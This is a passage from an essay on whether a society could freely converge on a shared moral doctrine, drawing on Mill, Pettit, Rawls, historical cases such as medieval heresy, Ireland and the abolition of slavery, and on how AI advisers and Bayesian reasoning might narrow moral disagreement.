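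By Mill's standard, though, artificial dissent is second best. Just before he recommended the devil's advocate, he insisted that a person must hear objections from people who actually believe them and "defend them in earnest". A society in complete agreement would have no such people. Mill also considered whether specialists could study the objections on everyone's behalf, as the Catholic Church did when it let trusted clergy read heretical books but kept the books from most of the laity. He replied that even specialists can't know whether their answers are good enough unless the objectors are free to say they aren't.

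This gives the debating country a reason to value the 5% who still dissent, who know the opposing view because they hold it. In the shunning country, dissenters exist but keep quiet. In the schoolbook country, nobody persecutes dissenters, but most people have never met one, so they may have held the doctrine as a dead dogma from the start.

### Power that nobody uses

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would call people in the schoolbook country unfree even if no ruler had ever punished anyone. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

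Jonah Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020) examines one of Pettit's main arguments for this view. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave with a kind owner who never interfered would be free. Pettit finds that absurd and concludes that a person can be unfree merely because someone else has power over her. The IEET's *Freedom* describes another of Pettit's arguments, about a prisoner who learns to want only what the warden allows. He is no longer frustrated, but he hasn't freed himself by changing his wishes. People who share an official doctrine may be in a similar position, because they never want to say anything the ruler would punish and so never find out what he would do.

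Unused power can also change how people behave. In *Whose Realism?*, William Clare Roberts (2022) points out that people under someone's power often go along to avoid trouble, until the powerful hardly need to do anything. A century without punishment could therefore reflect either agreement or caution. Roberts suspects that theorists exaggerate how often oppressed people come to believe that their oppression is justified. He mentions that political organizers find it easy to persuade people that they deserve better, but much harder to persuade them that they can get it by joining up. If he is right, a ruler's schoolbooks may convince fewer people than Williams's test would lead us to fear, and more of the apparent agreement may be caution.

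On Pettit's view, everyone in the shunning country is unfree, including the sincere believers, because they too would lose their jobs if they changed their minds. People in the schoolbook country are also unfree, because nobody could stop the ruler if he decided to start punishing them. The debating country is the difficult case. If dissenters are safe there only because the majority happens to be tolerant, they depend on the majority's goodwill much as the slave depends on a kind owner. To be free in Pettit's sense, they need protection that the majority can't withdraw whenever it likes.

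The courts in the debating country are supposed to provide that protection. But if 95% of the population shares the doctrine, most of the judges, police and soldiers probably share it too. A wider agreement leaves fewer dissenters to check the majority. A country could respond by reserving some seats on its highest court for dissenters or by making the constitution very hard to amend, but it would have to do so before the dissenters became too few to insist on it.

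Any large group could gang up on one of its members, whatever the law says. If that possibility alone made people unfree, nobody would ever have been free. Roberts makes the idea of non-domination more usable by defining domination as a persistent power to interfere with someone that its holders can reasonably expect to use with impunity. We then have to show only that a majority couldn't reasonably expect to get away with attacking dissenters, not that it could never attack them.

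Philosophers still dispute whether domination is the right thing to worry about. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit answers a critic who thinks people should care instead about not being subordinate or inferior to others. A dissenter in the debating country could have every legal protection, and her neighbours could still regard her as inferior. Pettit's test has another gap, because a country can pass it without changing what anyone believes. If an elected parliament with proper checks replaced the ruler in the schoolbook country tomorrow, people might no longer be under anyone's arbitrary power, but they would still have the convictions he gave them.

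### Four conditions

We can turn these tests into four questions about any shared doctrine. The three countries give different answers:

| Question | Debating country | Shunning country | Schoolbook country |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did people come to agree? | By open argument, at least at first | Some by conviction, some out of fear | From books that left out the objections |
| Can they dissent without penalty? | Yes | No, they lose work and friends | Yes, so far |
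| Can they leave? | Yes, and they have little need to | Yes, if they start again abroad | Yes, but few see any reason to |
| Who could punish them? | The majority, if the courts failed | Employers and neighbours | The ruler |

The questions are worth keeping apart because a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. The shunning country might have reached its doctrine through excellent public debate a hundred years ago, but a woman could still lose her job for doubting it today.

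A bad start is easier to make up for. Nobody chooses her own upbringing, so an agreement can't be unfree merely because people learned the doctrine as children. Suppose a woman from the schoolbook country spends ten years abroad, hears the doctrine's best critics, could easily stay there, and goes home still convinced. It would be odd to call her agreement unfree because of what she read when she was seven. How people came to agree matters much more when they have had no such chance to reconsider.

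In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls argued that a right to emigrate doesn't make our acceptance of a government's authority free, because our language, culture and attachments shape us so early and so strongly. In a passage that Rossi quotes, he claimed only that over a lifetime we may come freely to accept a society's ideals by thinking about them, which he called "the outer limit of our freedom". If all of humanity shared the doctrine, emigrating wouldn't help a doubter from the shunning country, and her freedom would depend entirely on whether she could dissent safely at home.

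The debating country also has a problem its founders wouldn't have noticed. The people who settled on the doctrine by argument will choose their children's schoolbooks, and they will be tempted to treat the question as closed. If they leave out the objections, their grandchildren will learn the doctrine much as children in the schoolbook country do, even though no ruler planned it. To prevent this, nearly everyone would have to keep paying for the case against their own belief to be taught well, and accept that it will persuade some of their children.

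## Has a society ever kept a shared doctrine without force?

No large society is known to have kept nearly everyone in one comprehensive doctrine for centuries while leaving them free to reject it. The debating country, where 95% of people agree and the courts protect the rest, has no clear historical counterpart. That fits Rawls's claim that a society can keep sharing one doctrine only through force. But force explains less of the history than he supposed, even in his own example, medieval Europe.

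### Medieval Europe

Rawls thought medieval Europe stayed Catholic because the Inquisition suppressed heresy, but the dates fit this explanation poorly. In *The War on Heresy*, the historian R. I. Moore (2012) dates the growing use of force against heretics to between 1000 and 1250, the period of mass burnings, the crusade against the Cathars of southern France and the first papal inquisitors. In 1022, the king of France had a group of clergy burned at Orléans, the first known execution for heresy in western Europe for centuries.

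Rawls dated the oppression from the time of Augustine, who died in 430. For most of the next six centuries, western rulers rarely hunted heretics, yet Catholic Christianity spread, sometimes by force. Charlemagne, for example, made refusing baptism a capital crime for the Saxons he conquered. But their descendants stayed Christian for hundreds of years without an inquisition, probably because most of them couldn't read and seldom heard of any alternative.

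It is also unclear how much belief there was to preserve. John Arnold, in *Belief and Unbelief in Medieval Europe*, questions whether the period was a uniform "Age of Faith" and describes ordinary people who doubted or rejected what the Church told them. Inquisitors could make people attend Mass and keep quiet about their doubts, but outward conformity is easier to enforce than belief.

Historians disagree about why the persecution began. A review of Moore's *The War on Heresy* in the Jesuit magazine America (2012) describes two older explanations. One is that officials acted on a long-standing popular hatred of anyone unusual. The other is that they believed only orderly trials could prevent lynch mobs. Moore argues instead that rulers introduced persecution systematically, "through acts of state". A review of the book's French translation in La Vie des idées (2018) credits him with showing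 that the hunt for heretics played a decisive part in the making of states. Arnold's *Persecution and Power in Medieval Europe* (2018) adds that readers often think Moore blames an all-powerful Church, when he was mainly interested in the clerics who worked in royal and princely government.

Moore's account supports Rawls on one point, since officials used state power to persecute. But it weakens the claim that persecution was *needed* to keep Europe Catholic. If officials hunted heretics to extend their own authority, they might have done so even where the faith was in no danger.

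The danger may also have been smaller than the inquisitors believed. In the standard story, the Cathars had built a rival religious organisation by the late twelfth century. Moore helped establish the standard account of medieval heresy, but the Catholic magazine Commonweal reports that he now thinks most of it is wrong, including what the heretics were called. One of his reasons, summarised in Times Higher Education's *The War on Heresy*, is that historians used later sources to reconstruct earlier events. Other medievalists still believe in an organised Cathar church, so we can't be sure how strong a competitor the crusade destroyed.

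The best evidence for Rawls comes from what happened when enforcement broke down. Martin Luther survived in the 1520s because the ruler of Saxony protected him, and within two generations much of northern Europe had left the Catholic Church. Most of the new Protestant rulers then enforced doctrines of their own. England relaxed enforcement earlier than most, and from 1689 the law let most Protestants worship outside the Church of England, though it still kept those dissenters out of many public offices. When the government counted church attendance in 1851, about half was outside the Church of England.

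Within about 160 years of gaining a limited freedom to leave the Church of England, roughly half of England's churchgoers had left, though nearly all of them were still Christians. Whether the shared doctrine lasted therefore depends on which doctrine is meant. Unity around Anglicanism didn't survive toleration, but a large majority remained Christian well into the twentieth century.

### Nearly uniform countries

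Some countries have had very high agreement and very little visible persecution. Sweden in 1800 was almost entirely Lutheran, and its courts held few heresy trials. It is a weak counterexample to Rawls, though, since trials were rare partly because few people were willing to risk one. A law of 1726 banned private religious meetings, and Swedes who converted to Catholicism could be exiled. A court exiled six women for converting as late as 1858, and Swedes did not gain an unrestricted right to leave the state church until 1951.

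Ireland is a better candidate. After independence it was a democracy whose constitution guaranteed freedom of conscience, and in 1961 about 95% of people in the Republic were Catholic. Nobody went to prison for leaving the Church, and anyone could move to Britain, as hundreds of thousands did in the 1950s, mostly for work.

Several things kept Irish Catholicism strong. Partition in 1921 had left most of the island's Protestants in Northern Ireland. The state banned divorce, the sale of contraceptives and many books. The Church ran most of the schools. People who openly broke with it could lose their jobs or their families' support. Religious orders confined thousands of women in laundries, some only for having a child outside marriage.

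The law alone would not have produced 95%, because it never required anybody to believe. Upbringing and social cost did much more, which is evidence against Rawls's claim that only *state* power can sustain a shared doctrine. But by most tests of free agreement, much of this pressure would count as coercion, whoever applied it. The pressure also stopped working. By 2022 the Catholic share had fallen to 69%, and Irish voters had legalised divorce, same-sex marriage and abortion, all against the Church's teaching. Greater wealth, better schooling and the exposure of abuse by clergy all contributed, so we can't attribute the whole decline to people's greater freedom to leave.

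Rawls himself imagined a counterexample in his later work on international justice. He described "decent hierarchical peoples", whose governments follow a shared religious or moral idea of the common good but respect basic human rights and consult everyone through representative bodies. He thought most of their citizens could freely support these governments. Critics replied that this contradicts the fact of oppression, which implies that a society organised around one comprehensive doctrine needs oppression to stay that way.

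*Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* defends Rawls by arguing that a state can restrict differences without oppressing anyone. Calling a use of power oppressive requires a standard for how a state should use power. In Rawls's work on democracies, that standard is the set of liberal freedoms. A non-liberal society has not promised those freedoms, so a restriction that would be oppressive in a democracy might not be oppressive there.

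This removes the contradiction but makes the fact of oppression harder to test. Sweden's ban on private religious meetings was oppressive by liberal standards, so Sweden supports Rawls. But a milder version of the law might be acceptable by the standard for decent peoples, and a country that stayed Lutheran under it would then have kept its doctrine without oppression. The liberal standard is the appropriate one for a civilization that hopes to converge freely, and by that standard an imaginary decent people doesn't show that free convergence is possible.

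### Communities that people can leave

Small voluntary communities can keep a demanding doctrine without state power. The Amish, a Christian group in North America with more than 400,000 members, baptise people only once they are old enough to choose, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Roughly 85% of their children join the church.

The choice to join the Amish church is less open than it sounds, because isolation and the threat of shunning both help to keep people in. Most Amish children leave school at about fourteen, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972, and grow up without television or the internet. A young person who declines baptism can usually stay on good terms with her family, but if she joins and later leaves, the community may shun her for life.

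The community also stays united because the other 15% move away. Amish couples have six or seven children on average, so the group grows even though it loses members in every generation and converts almost nobody. In a civilization that included everyone, people who left the faith would still be part of the civilization. If the whole world started out Amish, and 15% of adherents left in each generation and never came back, the Amish would be a minority after five generations.

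The kibbutzim of Israel are a secular example. The first, founded in 1910, set out to live by a socialist ideal in which members owned everything in common and received the same whatever job they did. Members made decisions by vote and could leave whenever they liked, and many of their children left. Most kibbutzim kept to the ideal for two or three generations. They began to abandon it after a debt crisis in the 1980s, and most now pay different wages for different work.

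This is close to what Rawls predicted for a society of sincere followers of Mill, which would refuse to use force and so lose its agreement. The kibbutzim are an imperfect test, because their debts might have ended equal pay even if everyone had still believed in it. But volunteers founded them, they controlled their own schools, and anyone who disagreed could leave, yet they still did not keep their doctrine for a century.

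### Barry's objections

In a 1995 article on *Political Liberalism*, the British philosopher Brian Barry argued that Rawls was wrong to rebuild his theory around the problem of stability. Barry's objections are philosophical, but historical evidence is relevant to them.

Barry admitted that his own theory of justice was contentious. Feltham explains in *Value Engaged* that critics have turned this point against Rawls, who expected people to agree about justice while they disagreed about religion. The opposite happened in the United States in 1861. Most people in the North and the South were Protestants, and Abraham Lincoln said near the end of the Civil War that both sides "read the same Bible and pray to the same God". They were fighting over slavery, which is a question of justice.

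Feltham replies on Rawls's behalf that only *reasonable* people have to agree, and that a slaveholder who refuses to offer fair terms to the people he enslaves is not reasonable. This protects Rawls's theory but doesn't help predict whether real people will agree more easily on justice than on religion.

Barry also asked why Rawls needed an overlapping consensus. If it is unreasonable to base a political order on views that conflict with justice as fairness, then the argument for justice as fairness is complete whether or not anybody accepts it. Feltham replies that Rawls wanted a society that was stable in practice, which requires people to support it. The history of slavery supports Feltham's reply. Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slaveholding in the fourth century with arguments that many modern readers would accept, but these had almost no effect on the law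 for well over a thousand years.

Another objection, which Seleme's *El problema de la estabilidad* attributes to Barry, is that the ideal society of *A Theory of Justice* did not depend on a comprehensive doctrine. Barry thought that even if Rawls had extended his principles to the rest of morality, they would only have limited what people may do to each other, leaving everyone free to decide what to live for. Seleme disagrees, because rules for every human relationship, including those inside families and private associations, go far beyond politics.

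If Barry is right, a whole society could share a great deal of morality without falling under Rawls's charge.

### Slavery

The rejection of slavery is probably the most impressive moral convergence in history. In 1750 slavery was legal throughout the European colonies in the Americas and in much of Africa and Asia, and very few people campaigned to end it. Today no country's law lets one person own another, and hardly anyone defends the practice.

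Argument and protest did much to bring about the abolition of slavery. British abolitionists founded a national campaign in 1787. In 1792 about 400,000 people signed petitions to Parliament against the slave trade, and several hundred thousand stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. Enslaved people also fought for themselves. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti. Tens of thousands rose in Jamaica at the end of 1831, less than two years before Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse give this kind of self-advocacy much of the credit for past moral progress. They warn that it can't help beings that can't speak for themselves, such as chickens, or AI systems designed never to complain.

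But MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that many countries gave up slavery under British pressure. After Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, it pushed other governments into treaties and sent warships to enforce them. Over the next sixty years its navy seized about 1,600 ships and freed around 150,000 people.

We can partly separate the effects of force and persuasion in Brazil. Its government outlawed the import of slaves in 1831 to satisfy Britain, then let traders bring in hundreds of thousands more. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or burned slave ships. Within months Brazil passed a stricter law, which it enforced, and the trade soon collapsed. Slavery itself lasted until 1888, when Brazilians, free and enslaved, brought it to an end after a large domestic campaign and after thousands of people had walked off the plantations. In the United States,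 persuasion failed in the South, and slavery ended there only through war.

The convergence against slavery was not free from start to finish, but governments used force mainly against slaveholding and much less against the opinion that slavery was right. They still forbid the practice, though an American today has a constitutional right to publish a defence of it. Anyone who did so would lose friends and perhaps a job, so a few people may be hiding their views, but probably not many. For several generations, nearly everyone has believed that slavery is wrong, without a state punishing people who reject that belief.

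Shared opposition to slavery would be a clear counterexample to Rawls if it were a comprehensive doctrine, but it is a single judgment. Quakers and evangelicals opposed slavery as a sin, utilitarians opposed it because of the suffering it caused, and the people who escaped from Brazilian plantations didn't need a theory to oppose it. Their agreement about slavery did not lead them to agree about anything else.

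### Mormon polygamy

MacAskill and Moorhouse's other main example, Mormon polygamy, is closer to a doctrine. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church taught that God approved of men having several wives, and tied the practice to its beliefs about the afterlife. The US government set out to end it. Congress banned polygamy in the territories in 1862. In the 1880s federal courts jailed more than a thousand men, and new laws took the vote away from polygamists and let the government seize the Church's property. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he had received a revelation to stop.

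Some leaders kept performing plural marriages in secret for more than a decade. Then the Church began to expel people who entered them, and the most determined believers formed breakaway groups, some of which still practise polygamy. Everyone else brought up their children without it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and use the case to argue that people who have to conform outwardly often change their beliefs to match in the end.

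The government had to use force to change the belief but needed very little to keep it changed, which is the reverse of what Rawls's persistence claim would lead us to expect. In 2020 Utah reduced polygamy between consenting adults to a minor offence, and mainstream Mormons did not return to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention West Germany and Japan, where the victors of the Second World War imposed democracy and most people kept supporting it long after the occupations ended.

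If thirty years of pressure can change what people's great-grandchildren sincerely believe, that is more worrying for anyone hoping for a free convergence than Rawls's prediction that only constant oppression can maintain a shared doctrine. We could at least see constant oppression. But after such pressure ends, a society might look free, and be free in most ways, while sharing values that somebody once forced on it.

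### Why history can't settle the question

Governments have rarely left people free long enough to test whether a shared doctrine can last without force. Most democracies in which all adults can vote are about a century old, or roughly four generations. If everyone began with the same doctrine and 5% of its adherents left in each generation, it would still have 81% of the population after four generations if nobody returned, and 86% if a fifth of the dissenters returned in each generation. The doctrine would keep its majority permanently only in the second case, but historians could not tell the two cases apart with so few countries to study and so much else changing in them.

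Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Persecution makes a society more uniform, but it is also easier in a society that is already uniform, because the victims are few and have no powerful friends. Where we find both persecution and uniformity, as in medieval France or Lutheran Sweden, we can't assume that the doctrine would have collapsed without force.

In almost every case where a doctrine lasted, most people had little access to the arguments against it. A Saxon peasant relied on his priest for religious teaching, and an Irish schoolgirl in 1950 had teachers from a religious order and a censored library. No past society had AI advisers. A child could ask them for the strongest case against what her parents believe, but a government could also instruct them to leave that case out.

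## Which causes of moral disagreement could AI remove?

A very capable AI adviser could remove much of the moral disagreement that comes from ignorance and bad reasoning, but it would have less effect on disagreement about how much different values matter. This bears on Rawls's argument in *Justice as Fairness* that pluralism is permanent in a free democracy because "we cannot eliminate these burdens" of judgment. The book grew out of lectures he gave in the 1980s, when no machine could quickly review all the research on a subject.

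Rawls arrived at the burdens by comparing morality with natural science, where people who reason together sincerely seem to agree eventually. He listed five obstacles that keep reasonable people from agreeing in the same way about religion and morality, and added a related point from Isaiah Berlin in a footnote.

The debate over whether doctors may help dying patients end their lives involves all of these causes. Suppose everyone in this debate has an honest AI adviser and listens to it. Whether real systems would instead steer people's opinions is a separate problem.

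### Rawls's five burdens

One cause of moral disagreement is evidence that conflicts or is hard to assess. Opponents of assisted dying often fear that relatives will push old or disabled patients into it, while supporters think that safeguards can prevent this. An AI adviser could compare the medical records of every country that has tried it and tell both sides which studies are badly designed. People need this help. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe a classic 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty saw the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each side became more convinced of its own view. But an adviser can't analyse what nobody recorded, and a hospital's files won't show that a son kept hinting to his father that the nursing home was expensive.

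People who agree about which considerations matter may still give them different weights. Two nurses comparing assisted-dying laws might both care about a patient's right to choose and about protecting patients who feel they are a burden. Yet one would accept a few wrongful deaths to spare thousands of people weeks of agony, and the other would accept none. An AI adviser could estimate how many wrongful deaths and how many weeks of agony to expect under each law, but those estimates would not determine how much agony it takes to outweigh one wrongful death. Morton adds that reasonable people may disagree about which considerations are relevant, as a believer and an atheist do about whether human life belongs to God.

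Rawls also thought that all our concepts are vague to some degree. A law might allow assisted dying only for patients with a "terminal" illness and "unbearable" suffering. AI could make "terminal" more precise by predicting more accurately how long a patient will live. It could also detect when people use one word in two senses. Some people use "dignity" to mean control over one's own body, and others use it to mean a worth that every human being has in any condition. Part of their disagreement would disappear once they saw this.

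Other cases would stay unclear, such as whether severe depression counts as unbearable suffering. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that such questions always have a single correct answer. For example, people could extend their existing moral practices in several ways to decide whether using pigs in medical experiments is acceptable. Perhaps none of these ways is uniquely correct, even though people care a great deal about the result. He also suggests that some unclear cases matter less than clear ones. If we can't tell whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive, the features that make us unsure may also make its survival less important. This doesn't apply to severe depression, because the suffering is serious whether or not we call it unbearable.

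Rawls's fourth burden is that people's whole lives shape how they assess evidence and weigh values. A woman who watched her mother beg to die will probably read a bill on assisted dying differently from a disabled man whose doctors once assumed he would rather be dead. An AI adviser could tell each of them about the other's life, and perhaps let them experience something like it. Rawls said we cannot tell how much our experience affects our judgment, but an AI might be able to estimate this by comparing millions of people with different histories. It might tell the woman, for example, that she would probably oppose the bill if her mother had died peacefully.

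But it isn't obvious what she should do with this information. She could discount her experience as a source of bias, or say that it taught her something about dying that luckier people don't know. Rawls thought that the variety of jobs, social groups and ethnic backgrounds in a modern society was enough to make people's judgments diverge on most complicated questions. Giving everyone the same experiences would remove this burden, but no free society could do it.

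The remaining burden is that there are often different kinds of considerations on both sides of a question, which makes it hard for even one person to reach an overall judgment. A doctor may have promised a patient that she won't let him suffer, believe that doctors must never kill, and know that his children want more time with him. She has no common unit for weighing these considerations, and her decision might change from one day to the next. An adviser could help her become more consistent by reminding her what she decided in similar cases, but a colleague could become just as consistent and reach the opposite conclusion.

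Rawls concluded that on many of the most important political questions, fully reasonable people are highly unlikely to agree even after free and open discussion. He denied that this was scepticism, because a question can have a right answer that people find very hard to agree on. So an AI might discover the truth about assisted dying and still leave many careful people unconvinced.

### Values that can't all fit

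Berlin (1909–1997), a British historian of ideas, gave a reason for disagreement that would remain even if everyone knew everything. As Rawls summarised it in his footnote, any system of institutions has only a "limited social space", so a society has to choose among the values it could realize. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, Berlin said that as a student he had assumed the true answers to moral questions must fit together like pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, until Machiavelli changed his mind. Machiavelli thought that a republic like ancient Rome needed proud and forceful citizens, and that ruthless men would trample on people who lived by Christian humility. He said that a society could not be built on both kinds of virtue, but he didn't say that the Christian virtues were false.

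Berlin's main example of conflicting values was liberty and equality. If the strong are completely free, the weak will not have a decent life, and protecting the weak means restraining the strong. He thought the idea of a perfect world without such conflicts made no sense. He argued that anyone who described one would be using the words "liberty" and "equality" to mean something else.

A smaller case is a town deciding whether to close its shops on Sundays. Some residents want a shared day of rest, and others want to shop when they like. Robots could staff the shops so nobody would have to work. But no adviser, however intelligent, could make the streets both silent and full of shoppers.

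Berlin's point doesn't apply to every conflict, since some come from scarcity or poor technology. Safer surgery, for example, has made it rare for doctors to have to choose between saving a mother and saving her baby during a difficult birth, although nobody ever settled whose life should come first. AI could make other conflicts rarer in the same way. If it led to much better pain relief, fewer patients would ask to die, and the argument over assisted dying would matter to fewer people even if neither side changed its mind. Berlin himself thought societies could soften their conflicts through compromise but never get rid of them all.

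### The case for optimism

Rawls may have mistaken the limits of human brains for the limits of reason. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that philosophers have made slow progress on their oldest problems because the human cortex is badly suited to the work. He compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can only just do philosophy. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, quotes the passage. If Bostrom was right, two thousand years of disagreement among philosophers is weak evidence about what better thinkers would conclude.

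MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much apparent moral disagreement may really be about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disputes may depend on what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "transparent" errors, which a person recognises as soon as someone points them out. Suppose a man opposes assisted dying because he thinks no law should stand if anyone could abuse it. If an adviser asked him whether he would also abolish wills, since people have murdered for an inheritance, he would probably see at once that he needs a better argument.

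Nobody knows what share of moral disagreement comes from errors like these. Professional philosophers spend their careers pointing out each other's mistakes and still disagree widely, which suggests that correcting errors may not remove much of the disagreement. An optimist can reply that philosophers all have human brains, so they may share errors that they can't detect in each other.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for hope is that philosophy needs few experiments, so AIs could do it quickly. Another is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe didn't appear five minutes ago looking old. Evolution never selected humans for philosophical ability, which seems to have come with general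 intelligence, and the same might happen with machines.

Recent results in mathematics give this some support, since mathematics doesn't need experiments either. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Mathematicians had struggled with both problems for decades.

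But people accepted these results because they could check them. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A mathematician who had always believed the conjecture could check the algebra and change her mind the same day. If an AI announced that equality matters more than liberty, she would have no comparable way to check the claim. Developers have the same difficulty in training. They can reward a model for correct proofs, but to reward it for correct moral conclusions, they would already need to know which conclusions are correct.

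Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways around this. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever they conclude. The resulting AIs are slightly better philosophers than their graders, and they grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on graders recognising better philosophy than they can write, which most readers of great philosophers can do to some extent. It would fail if the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian were equally good philosophers, because the grading would then favour neither.

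The second plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust the best one on moral questions. That seems reasonable if good reasoning is much the same in every subject. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that getting morality right may depend on starting from the right intuitions, and an AI can be excellent at forecasting elections without having them. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar methods in mathematics and science than in ethics, where the methods people trust may depend on accidents of human psychology.

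A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) goes further and argues that value and obligation presuppose human feelings, which AI lacks, so AI can't help a philosopher understand them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that AIs learn many human intuitions from human writing, and that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should build conscious AIs to do the work. The objection also doesn't rule out every kind of help, since an adviser doesn't have to feel grief to notice that an argument contradicts itself or relies on a false statistic. It has more force against an AI that tells people how bad grief is, because an AI without feelings could know this only from what people have written.

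### When shared evidence brings people together

When people disagree about a fact, we can calculate how much shared evidence should narrow their disagreement. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that a proposed law on assisted dying would lead relatives to pressure patients, and Ben is 10% confident. They then learn the results of three independent studies, and both agree that each result is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

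Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each person multiplies their odds by ten for every study. Ana starts at odds of 9 to 1 and ends at 9,000 to 1. Ben starts at 1 to 9 and ends at 1,000 to 9, or about 111 to 1.

| Studies seen | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| One | 98.9% | 52.6% |
| Two | 99.9% | 91.7% |
| Three | 99.99% | 99.1% |

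The two began 80 percentage points apart and finished less than one point apart, without either deferring to the other. An AI that could find or produce three such studies would have ended their dispute.

Two famous theorems about rational disagreement seem to imply something similar in general. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the first in 1976, and Econlib (2015) quotes a summary of it by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. The theorem applies to people who follow Bayes' rule and have a *common prior*, meaning they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Their current opinions must also be *common knowledge*, meaning each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Such people cannot disagree about how probable something is.

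The reason is that another person's opinion summarises what they know. Suppose Ana learned that Ben's estimate was 10%, and knew that he would agree with her if he had seen her evidence. She would conclude that he had seen strong evidence on the other side. She would lower her estimate, he would raise his for the same reason, and they would keep adjusting until they agreed.

AI could make it much easier to exchange opinions, but it could not give people a common prior. A woman raised Catholic and a man raised atheist may disagree about God because they started from different assumptions. If so, the theorem does not apply to them, because it assumes a common prior.

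In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that does allow for different starting points. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the people in Aumann's theorem share a prior and have private information, whereas those in Blackwell and Dubins's have different priors and share their information. Two people watch the same endless stream of observations and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the first person gives zero probability to every event that the second person gives zero probability to, then by her calculation there is a probability of 1 that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero as the observations accumulate.

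If the condition holds in both directions, each person expects to end up agreeing with the other. In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) say more simply that the two people must "agree on what events are possible".

QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by giving heads a chance of about 11% on the next flip, and the other about 89%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next one differ by only about one percentage point. (For a coin with one fixed bias, a different theorem guarantees the result, but the effect is the same.)

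Nielsen and Stewart explain why we shouldn't expect this in every dispute. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, but real people see only a finite amount of evidence, and finite evidence can push rational people further apart. In one of their examples, this happens to two pollsters without either making a mistake. They are forecasting an election with four candidates, two from each party. One pollster gives the first party a 42% chance of winning, and the other gives it 58%. Both then learn who won the primaries. The first pollster thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers his forecast to 33%. The second thinks the same candidate is the strongest of the four and raises hers to 67%.

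Nielsen and Stewart also deny that rationality requires people to agree on what is possible. If an atheist gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can change it under Bayes' rule, and someone who thinks God might exist can't count on ever agreeing with him. When Nielsen and Stewart slightly relaxed the condition that people agree on what is possible, they found that a rational person must be certain that she and the other person will end up either agreeing or polarized, but she can't always rule out polarization.

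For moral disagreement, the hardest assumption to meet may be that observations eventually settle every question the two people care about. We can learn how often a coin lands heads by flipping it enough times, but it is much less clear what we could observe, even over infinite time, that would show how much liberty matters compared with equality.

### When people weigh values differently

Suppose Ana and Ben now disagree about whether parents should be free to choose any school or a lottery should assign every child to one. They agree completely about the effects of each policy. On a scale from 0 to 10, parental choice scores 10 for liberty and 4 for equality, while the lottery scores 5 for liberty and 8 for equality. Ana gives liberty a weight of 0.7 and equality 0.3, and Ben does the reverse.

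For Ana, parental choice is worth (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 4) = 8.2 and the lottery is worth 5.9. For Ben, parental choice is worth 5.8 and the lottery 7.1, so they rank the two policies in opposite orders. An AI could confirm the scores with more studies, but neither would have a reason to switch, because they both already accept them. New facts would help only if the scores were wrong. For example, if parental choice turned out to score 5 for liberty because most parents had only one school within reach, both would prefer the lottery.

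The adviser could also look for a third policy, such as letting parents choose but making popular schools fill their places by lottery, with free buses for everyone. If that scored 9 for liberty and 7 for equality, it would be worth 8.4 to Ana and 7.6 to Ben, so both would prefer it to the other two policies. Finding such policies may be one of the most useful things AI could do about moral disagreement, and it doesn't require changing anyone's values. But once no policy is left that both prefer, the choice again depends on how much weight liberty and equality are given.

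People's weights are less fixed than this example suggests, and argument is one of the things that can change them. Ben may give liberty a low weight because he assumes that most parents choose schools badly, which is a factual belief that an adviser could test. Ana may discover that she has supported limits on liberty in dozens of other cases, so that her own judgments imply a weight nearer 0.5, and she might then revise hers. They could also agree about schools without having the same weights. Anyone who gives liberty a weight above 4/9, or about 0.44, prefers parental choice to the lottery, so Ben would only have to move from 0.3 to 0.45.

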